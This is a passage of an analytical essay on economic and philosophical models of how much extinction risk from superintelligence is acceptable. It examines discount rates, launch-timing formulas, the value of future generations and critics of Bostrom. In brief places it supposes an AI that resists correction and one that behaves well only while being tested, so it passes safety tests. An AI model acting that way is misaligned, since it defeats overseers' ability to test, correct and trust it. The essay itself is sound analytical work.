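They also consider the case where extinction is certain. On their main assumptions, the planner would accept it if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is almost entirely because of the discount rate, since at 3% a year anything that happens 196 years from now gets only 0.28% of its full weight. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner would insist on more than 3,500 years. The planner's willingness to accept certain extinction in exchange for two rich centuries is a good reason to doubt that a 3% discount rate suits this question.

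Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient planner accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction, but this is true with logarithmic utility and not at their preferred curvature of 1.5. With logarithmic utility, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest risk the planner accepts from 45% to 88%. At a curvature of 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%, in line with Jones's result for an AI that brings only wealth.

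Two other cases concern delayed dangers. In the first, an AI starts with the right goals but could resist correction when circumstances change and kill everyone 50 years later. The planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance of this, on top of a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction. In the second, the yearly risk keeps rising, even slowly, as consumption grows, and the planner rejects the AI.

### Can growth make people safer?

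Jones, in the single-gamble model, and Growiec and Prettner, in their main calculation, assume there is no extinction risk without advanced AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop this assumption and argue that faster technological development usually lowers the total risk of existential catastrophe in the long run.

One model assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Humanity's chance of surviving for ever depends on the sum of these yearly risks. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, whatever the growth rate. If it eventually falls, faster growth gets people through the dangerous period sooner. For example, a dangerous period of 100 years with a risk of 0.2% a year carries a total risk of about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and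 the total risk is about 10%.

Stopping can then be the worst choice, because it keeps the hazard at its present level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear stand-offs again, and repeating this enough times would presumably end in disaster.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard can eventually fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk can therefore rise at first, while poor societies accept dangerous technologies for the sake of growth, and fall later. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as economies develop.

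In their model, A is the most that people could consume at a given level of technology, and x is the fraction they choose to consume. The yearly hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where β is larger than both α and 1. Suppose α = 1, β = 2, and technology becomes 100 times as productive. If people still consume everything they can, the hazard also rises 100-fold. If they consume only about 3% of what they could, the hazard falls to a tenth of its original level, and they are still three times as rich as before. Survival and rising consumption can therefore go together, but people might have to give up much of their potential consumption, about 97% in this example.

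Some evidence suggests that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the growth of research on alternative energy. Health care is weak evidence, though, because patients buy it largely for themselves. A country that pays to reduce extinction risk also protects everyone else, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

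According to a commenter on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman made a related objection to a 2020 draft of the theory. He objected that the draft treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world, when real governments compete. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough. In the 2020 draft, Aschenbrenner also conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the economy and returns to research diminish rapidly.

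According to a forum *Summary* of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper tied risk to consumption, although the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The later version makes risk depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

Their result also requires dangerous and protective technologies to speed up together. In their example, protection improves at a fixed pace, however fast other technology advances. Slow growth then leaves humanity a chance of surviving forever, but growth above a certain speed reduces that chance to zero. AI could easily produce this situation if it sped up the design of pathogens while parliaments and safety inspectors worked no faster than before.

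Some risks come from developing a technology rather than from living with it. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, running it sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never running it avoids that risk. In the revised paper, quoted in part in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster growth increases this kind of risk if the hazard rises proportionally more than the pace of experiments. This would happen if, for example, rushed laboratories made more mistakes per experiment.

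Jones's single gamble is a risk of this kind, so the case for getting through a dangerous period quickly doesn't justify taking it sooner. That case supports the gamble only if the new technology would also reduce other dangers. In the abstract of the revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the more limited claim that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Growth and safety conflict only above that rate, where people again need a risk cutoff.

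Even when acceleration lowers the total risk, it may raise the risk over the next few decades. People alive now would bear that increase, while their descendants would get most of the extra safety.

### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk below the cutoff may still be worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that is roughly 5% of output a year, counting only people who are already alive.

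His full model assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy, according to the March 2025 draft, is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages more than 8% of output a year.

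These figures are hard to reconcile with the draft's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per American and, on the model's assumptions, would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. The mismatch seems to arise because the formula measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years.

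Spending 1% of output on safety for ten years costs about 8,500 dollars per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, the spending would have to reduce it by about a twelfth. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones writes that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. Whether it is justified in practice depends mainly on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

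Growiec and Prettner report an even greater willingness to pay. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, their planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds because an economy growing at that speed becomes eight times as large in seven years, so people would start out very poor but always be about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. They cite an estimate that the world spent about 50 million dollars on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has probably grown since then, but 1% of American output would be nearly 300 billion dollars a year.

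## Could the prospect of much longer lives justify a high risk?

In Jones's model, halving the death rate justified far more extinction risk than infinite wealth did. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes a much larger medical gain, in which superintelligence cures ageing and people can expect another 1,400 years of life. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and works out how much risk they should accept to gain those years.

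### Roulette or surgery

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play roulette stays safe, while humanity has no safe option. He compares the choice to heart surgery instead. Without surgery, a patient with advanced coronary disease may have only months to live, because a risk of death that is small on any one day adds up. A bypass operation could kill him immediately or give him many more years in better health.

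A recent book against superintelligence is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since disease, accidents or old age will eventually kill everyone now alive. Humanity would also remain exposed to war, engineered diseases and dangers from future inventions.

He is right that refusal has a downside, but the two sentences about everyone dying describe different events. Without superintelligence, people die one at a time and their children carry on, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody alive. The surgery comparison treats these as equivalent because a patient decides only about his own life. It also exaggerates the urgency for most people. A healthy 20-year-old is more like someone with a disease that will kill him in sixty years, who might sensibly wait for a better surgeon.

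### A cutoff of 97%

In Bostrom's first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people would live about 40 more years on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, so people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

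Launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below a cutoff of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140, even though everyone would probably die on the first day. If success brought 60 years instead of 1,400, the cutoff would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom's calculation shows when launching would raise the life expectancy of people now alive. He does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable, and he warns that a judgement about what is best overall would have to include other important factors. When a reader took 97% as an acceptable level of risk, Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that. However, the title of his table begins "Acceptable AI-risk", which encourages this misreading.

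### When to launch, rather than whether

Humanity could postpone superintelligence while researchers make it safer, just as a patient can postpone an operation. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait.

Let p be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and suppose that safety work reduces it at a yearly rate r. One more year of work raises the chance of surviving the launch by about r × p. During that year a fraction m₀ of people die of ordinary causes, and they lose their chance, 1 − p, of a very long life. The survivors do at least get to live the extra year, which is worth 1/1,400 of a very long life. Call that m₁. The gain from waiting equals the loss when r × p = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁, or

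p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The launch threshold is the level of risk above which it is better to wait and below which it is better to launch. Bostrom sets m₀, the annual death rate, at 2.5% because a constant rate at that level gives a life expectancy of 40 years.

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, people should wait 9.4 years for it to fall to that level. At the model's death rate, about a fifth of those now alive would die during the wait, but average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

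| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The 31 years follow from Bostrom's formula. His own table has 14.3 years, which seems to repeat the figure for a starting risk of 80%.)

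Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch. Suppose the starting risk is 50%. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, a year's delay improves the odds by half a percentage point but loses more than one point to ordinary deaths, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If it removes 90% each year, the risk falls to about 1% after 1.7 years, and further delay gains little. The longest delays are justified at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years to bring the risk down to a low level.

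### How many people die while waiting?

The 2.5% death rate greatly overstates the harm of short delays. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years, because most people now alive will die several decades from now. A constant 2.5% rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years.

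This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, but it greatly affects when to launch. With the actual death rate and a 10% yearly reduction in risk, the launch threshold falls from 19% to about 6%, then rises slightly as today's population ages. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about ten years instead of eight months.

### Binder's rule for humanity as a whole

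In 2021 Binder proposed a simpler rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He considered only whether humanity survives, so the only reason not to wait is the chance that something else, such as an engineered disease, causes extinction first. His rule is to wait as long as another year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and other dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.1%, the rule is to launch when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1%.

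Bostrom's threshold of 19% comes from almost the same formula. The main difference is that he uses the yearly chance that a person dies, where Binder uses the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. Much of the gap between 1% and 19% therefore comes from whether the harm of delay is measured by the risk to a person or the risk to humanity.

Binder warned that this difference could be dangerous. A government that fears nuclear war may put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, and by the same rule it should launch once the risk falls to about 9%. Suppose researchers publish a safety technique that cuts the risk from 15% to 5%. The government, which would not have launched before, now launches at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk is 1%. The technique makes the system safer but exposes the world to a 5% risk that it would not otherwise have faced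 yet. If the government would have ignored the rule and launched at 15% anyway, the technique reduces the danger.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements, and the table shows their cumulative effect. The delays are his figures for safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year, and the cutoffs follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Cutoff if the choice is now or never | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk |
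|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Adding life that is twice as good | 72% | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Adding curvature in years of life | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years cuts the 97% by more than half. At 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth only 33, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. People then gain less from the launch but still risk losing just as much in the near future. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterward would be far better than life now, because an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon.

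The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the best delay, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, at the same discount rate and pace of safety work, people should launch immediately only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that, they should wait for safety work to improve their odds of reaching it.

The last refinement is the curvature of utility in years of life, rather than in consumption. Bostrom takes a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. Someone with that curvature would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately in return for doubling their remaining lifespan, which seems very high. A curvature of 0.8 would reduce the cutoff in the last row from 61% to about 22%. The 0.26 is one of the least certain numbers in the paper, because the studies behind it are very weak evidence of how people would value a ninth century of life.

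Some people hold a stronger view, that a life is more or less complete at about 70 and further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, and accepting it would make the best delays much longer. He suspects that people find it plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they want to live another thousand years.

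### Before and after the technology exists

Safety work may go faster once researchers can study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system already exists, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. By then the risk has fallen to about 26%. Waiting longer would still make the launch safer, but too slowly to make up for the deaths during the wait and the discounting of later benefits.

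If the system would normally take ten years to build, the same reasoning favours building it faster. Suppose ordinary safety work would remove 5% of the risk each year during that decade. Building at the normal pace and then pausing for 1.3 years would reduce the risk from 50% to about 16%. Bostrom's calculation still favours what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": building the system as soon as possible, pausing for the same 1.3 years and launching at a 26% risk.

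This result also depends on the inflated death rate and on discounting. With the actual death rate and no discounting, people alive today live longer on average under the slower path, roughly 1,090 years compared with 1,025 under the faster one. With a 3% discount rate, the faster path still comes out better.

The bigger difficulty is that developers might not pause once they have built the system. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not pause for 1.3 years on its own without losing its lead. Competitors would have to agree to a pause of that length, or governments would have to impose it. If developers hurry to build the system and the pause then fails, people face the original 50% risk instead of 26%.

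Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could push the work into secret or military programmes, or allow faster computers to accumulate, which could make later progress more sudden. A temporary pause could also become permanent, which he compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water because "not today" always sounds reasonable. These dangers are reasons to avoid a badly designed pause, but several are also reasons not to race ahead in the expectation of a good pause later.

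If medicine cut ordinary death rates to 1 in 1,400 a year before the launch, the best pause in the first scenario would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 with a discount rate of 1.5%. If death rates doubled, perhaps because nearly superintelligent systems helped people make weapons, more people would die during the wait and the best pauses would be shorter.

### Testing the system first

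Unlike in the earlier models, people in Bostrom's last model don't know the risk. They begin by giving equal weight to seven possible values between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, they run a test. A system with a 30% risk of killing everyone fails the test 30% of the time.

By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. A single test can therefore separate terrible systems from fairly safe ones, but it can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule for launching early after repeated passes and continuing to work after failures.

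In the scenario where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a similar scenario with faster safety work, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Both results count as improvements because the delays fall more often on the systems that need them.

The model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. This assumption is wrong for the kind of system Scott Alexander fears, which behaves well only while people are checking it. Such a system would pass the tests, and people who followed the rule would launch it sooner as a result.

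### Objections that change the numbers

One objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom shows how the best delay would change if they did, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. If ordinary research had an even chance of giving everyone now alive the same 1,400 years, their expected remaining life without superintelligence would be 720 years instead of 40, and the risk cutoff in the first model would drop from 97% to 49%. In reply to critics, Bostrom has accepted that progress in longevity medicine would justify longer delays, but he notes that progress has been slow so far.

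In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for these other routes, including gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI systems that work only on medical problems. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom accepts that preservation may already work but notes that hardly anyone chooses it. If everyone did and it had a 50% chance of success, far fewer lives would be lost by waiting, and the launch threshold would fall from 19% to about 10%.

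Yudkowsky and Soares would think it a tragedy if people never built superintelligence, and they call "now or never" a false choice. That is a fair criticism of Bostrom's first model but not of the later ones, which are all about when to launch. They disagree with him most sharply about the facts, because they think a launch in anything like present conditions would almost certainly kill everyone. Under Bostrom's basic model, someone who puts the risk at 99% and expects safety work to remove 1% of it each year should wait 35 years, or 97 years with a 3% discount rate. If safety work achieves nothing, they should never launch. So a person could accept his whole framework and still support a long ban.

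The long lives might also go to only a few people. If a tenth of the population received the treatment and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff would fall to 77%. Failure could be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the system kept everyone else in servitude. Bostrom leaves this out, but notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of failure tolerable. It is hard to say which of these two possibilities matters more.

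People also care about more than the length of their own lives, such as whether their children live well. Bostrom argues that the effects of such concerns roughly cancel out, because grandparents may favour delay for the sake of their grandchildren while the young may favour haste for the sake of their parents. This is plausible for love between people who are alive now, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because there is no opposite wish to offset it.

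One could add that wish to the model as a negative value for extinction. If each person considered human extinction ten times as bad as losing 1,400 years of their own life, the 97% cutoff would fall to about 9%.

Even a modest concern for the future has a large effect on when to launch. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and selfish people do best to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19%. People who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make extinction less likely could wait nearly 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

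### Objections to the framework

Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Critics found this alarming. On the first model, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be an improvement, because the average would be 42 years, compared with 40 without a launch. The later models have similar implications. In one of them, the best time to launch is when the risk is 21%, which is equivalent to killing 1.7 billion people so that the rest can live longer.

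Bostrom replies that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. In the gamble, everyone faces the same odds and shares the same fate, while in the massacre some people die for the benefit of others. This is a good reason to think the massacre less fair. But the massacre would at least leave about 250 million survivors. If it is monstrous anyway, the gamble does not become acceptable just because it is fairer. The objection is to deciding by adding up years of life across people, so adjusting the death rate or the discount rate won't answer it.

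In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the framework for other reasons. He objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that an ordinary person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, and good evidence hardly exists. But if he is right, a defender of Bostrom's method would have to say that most people misunderstand their own interests, which Häggström regards as paternalism that nobody should practise with everyone's lives.

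He also objects that the paper does not address consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want their families put in danger for a possible cure. A high cutoff for acceptable risk does not answer this objection, because it does not show that people have agreed to the risk.

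Häggström is less fair about the numbers when he says that Bostrom sometimes recommends launching immediately at a risk as high as 95%. In the basic timing model, immediate launch is best at that risk only if safety work doesn't reduce the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best delay is 15.5 years.

The deepest disagreement is about leaving out future people. Häggström regards Bostrom's explicit restriction to existing people as a way to deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and fears that policymakers will read the paper as advice. Bostrom says that his analysis supports no particular policy. He has also told critics that this person-affecting view is not his considered position, but that it may be one part of a more complicated view that is correct. Philosophers, he says, often study one such part at a time. He argues that governments, too, spend far more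 on their present citizens than on future ones.

Governments do favour their present citizens, but they also plan decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste, and they can favour the living while still caring whether anyone comes after them. Studying one part of ethics at a time is reasonable as long as nobody treats the result as a complete ethical judgement. Bostrom's own 2003 argument, which counts the lives that extinction would prevent, can favour very long delays if they make extinction less likely.

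## How much does the loss of all future generations change the answer?

Bostrom's models of longer lives count only people who are already alive. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of the loss from extinction, which would also prevent all future generations from existing. The best-known statement of this view is on the last pages of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

### Peace, 99% and 100%

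Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, and surveys by Schubert and colleagues suggest he was right about that. He himself thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

His reason is that humanity could last far longer than it already has. The Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would take up less than a second. If one per cent of today's population survived, about 80 million people, their descendants could live through the rest of that history.

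Suppose the population stays at 10 billion and people live for 80 years. Then 125 million people would be born each year. Over a billion years, that makes about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ people, or roughly 16 million for each person alive today. Rendall quotes a lower estimate, according to which killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than killing 99% of people.

Parfit expected agreement from two groups: utilitarians, who would regret the lost happiness, and people who think the sum of happiness matters little but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. The second group would regret the achievements that extinction prevented. Their argument holds even without 10¹⁷ future people, provided the best achievements lie ahead. Parfit's own example of a field where they might was non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since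 about 1960.

The comparison also depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. If the 80 million had an even chance of recovering, the first war would eliminate half of the expected future, and the second would eliminate the other half as well. The two differences would then be about equal.

By the same reasoning, a 10% chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although the two are equivalent in Jones's model. Each means about 800 million expected deaths, but the chance of extinction also carries an expected loss of a tenth of all future lives, which on the figures above is another 16 million lives for each expected death. The certain death of 10% of people could itself make extinction more likely, for example through famine and war. If it raised the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, the two disasters would be about equally bad.

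### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from a much larger future, in which people settle other star systems. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time.

His higher estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He supposes that machines around one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a brain takes at most 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster could support 10³⁸.

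If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. The estimate without computers is about 30 trillion lives per second, which he describes as over ten trillion. The rounding doesn't affect his argument.

These numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can speed up or slow down progress only by years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last T years and each year would be equally valuable. A delay of D years then loses a fraction D/T of the future's value. An extra percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it. The two losses are equal when

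D = 0.01 × T.

If T is a billion years, D is 10 million years. Bostrom writes that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years", which fits a future of somewhat more than a billion years. If T is a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk by more than one in a billion.

The number of future lives cancels out of this ratio, so someone who doubts that computers could run minds can still accept it. The ratio does depend on the length of the future and the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only four months, and at 0.1% it is worth ten years. Bostrom says his argument can tolerate some discounting. The conclusion that safety matters more than speed may still hold with a little discounting, but the figure of ten million years does not.

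The ratio also changes the best time to launch a dangerous technology. In the earlier example, where safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people who cared only about their own life expectancy launched when the risk had fallen to 19%. People who count the whole future and face no other dangers should wait about 160 years, until the risk has fallen from 20% to about one in 100 million. If they face the 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers in Binder's example, they should launch after 28 years, when the technology's risk has fallen to about 1%.

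### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom reduces the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined the term, proposed a slightly different version: maximising the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. He offered this as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too.

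The rule does not allow people to trade survival for benefits. If humanity is safe without a technology, the risk cutoff is zero, however much the technology would improve life. If something else has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the technology would remove that danger, the cutoff is 10%. The simple formula gave 28% in the same case because it also included the 25% improvement in the future.

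But the rule favours long delays over permanent bans on dangerous technology, because existential risk also covers a permanent, drastic loss of potential. A civilisation that gave up advanced technology for good would count as a failure even if it survived comfortably.

The rule's main weakness is that it treats all acceptable outcomes as equally good. Suppose a technology would make every future century twice as good, and nothing else could ever do so. A utilitarian who did the sums would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to get it, because the length of the future multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, whereas someone who followed the rule strictly would refuse even a risk of one in a trillion. So the rule follows from utilitarian arithmetic only if the benefits are temporary or would arrive later anyway. *Astronomical Waste* mostly concerns the second case, since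 Bostrom asks when people will settle the stars.

### Reasons that don't depend on adding up lives

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also begins with humanity's potential. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, the Earth will be habitable for hundreds of millions of years more, and people might have trillions of years if they reached other stars. Ord compares humanity today to an infant. He also looks for reasons that would persuade people who distrust such large numbers.

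One reason to avoid extinction concerns the past. Thousands of generations built up the languages, knowledge and institutions that people have today. The living cannot give anything back to the dead, but they can pass on what they received. Extinction would prevent that and destroy most of what earlier people made. This reason applies even if humanity has only a few centuries left. In calculating the cutoff, it means giving extinction a negative value that does not grow with the length of the future. However, an obligation to past generations could also favour taking some risks, because they fought disease and poverty, and someone might honour them by completing that work.

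Another reason is that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it or make moral choices. If so, our extinction would end both understanding and moral choice in the universe, perhaps for good. How much this adds depends on how likely it is that we are alone, which nobody knows. Bostrom says in a related footnote that the larger the region of space we consider, the less sure we can be that another civilisation won't have settled much of it before we could get there. If others would use the resources there, human extinction would waste less of the universe.

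### Making people happy and making happy people

All these views except Ord's argument from the past treat the lost future as a large part of what makes extinction bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected the utilitarian version in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). He argued that a couple who decide not to have a child don't deprive anyone of a happy life, because the child never exists. Narveson later said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. By the same reasoning, preventing the existence of the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years harms none of them.

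On this view, extinction is still terrible for the people it kills. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive, a disaster he thought comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. He also saw that someone who counts only these losses has to balance safety against speed, the problem he took up in his 2026 paper.

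Parfit's objection to such views is the non-identity problem. Almost any large policy changes when people meet and have children, so after a few generations it has changed who exists. Imagine that a country adopts an energy policy that will leak radiation and kill thousands of people in 300 years. If the country had chosen differently, those people would never have been born. Their lives are worth living, so the policy is not worse for them and seems to be worse for nobody. Yet something must be wrong with it. This result worried Parfit so much that he suggested concealing it, if possible, from people who decide about nuclear energy.

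The same reasoning would justify a technology that slightly improved life today and was certain to kill everyone in 300 years. A defender of Narveson can reply that killing people wrongs them even if they owe their existence to the policy. That seems right, and it rules out the technology. But this reply still gives no weight to the people who would have been born after that.

Parfit also had trouble with the alternative. Adding up happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. The philosopher Owen Clifton, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, points out that losing a utopia to extinction would be terrible and losing a dystopia would not, even though the dystopia might contain more total happiness. For instance, 10 trillion people at a well-being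 of 1 have ten times the total of 10 billion people at a well-being of 100. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided all these problems.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, lists four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She judges these by contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only a person can reject a principle, and only because of how it affects someone. People who never exist have no complaint, and civilisation is not a person, so she accepts only the last two reasons.

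It follows that how humanity ends matters a great deal. If a machine killed everyone, that would amount to about 8 billion wrongful killings. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered as the population dwindled, there might be nothing wrong with the extinction that followed. Many people will find the second result hard to accept, but they could agree that such an extinction wouldn't be wrong and still think it a great pity.

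Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that people who might exist have no claim on us. They draw on Parfit's later suggestion that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. If that is right, possible people may have some claim to exist, though perhaps a much weaker one than a living person's claim to go on living. Even a weak claim could matter a lot if 10¹⁷ people have it and we may add their claims together. Contractualists usually refuse to add up claims, so on their theory the numbers might change little.

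### When the end of suffering counts in favour

Some philosophers think that a world without people would be better in at least one way. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, an empty world has an advantage and no drawback. Benatar would like humanity to die out by no longer having children, and he does not defend killing anyone. Other people reach a similar view by giving suffering more weight than happiness and counting the suffering of animals. Farmers raise tens of billions of land animals a year, many of them in terrible conditions.

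If the future is worse than nothing, the cutoff no longer limits how much risk is acceptable. Any technology that would improve such a future is worth using at any risk of extinction, however small its benefits, because extinction would also be an improvement.

Benatar's argument is implausible because it implies that a blissful life with one pinprick is worse than no life at all. Parfit rejected a related view, that extra happy people add value only up to a limit while extra suffering always counts in full. That view implies that a large enough population would be worse than none, even if nearly everyone in it thrived. The argument about animals is harder to dismiss, but human extinction would not end suffering in the wild, and humans are the only species that might one day reduce it.

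A more moderate view is that the future might turn out badly. If there is a 10% chance that it will be as bad as it would otherwise be good, its expected value falls from 100 to 80. That value falls by the same proportion with or without a new technology, so the cutoff for acceptable risk doesn't move unless the technology changes the chance of a bad future.

### Thorstad's objection

In his arithmetic, Bostrom assumes that humanity will last an extremely long time if it survives the present dangers. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people who think the risk of extinction is very high are not justified in assuming this.

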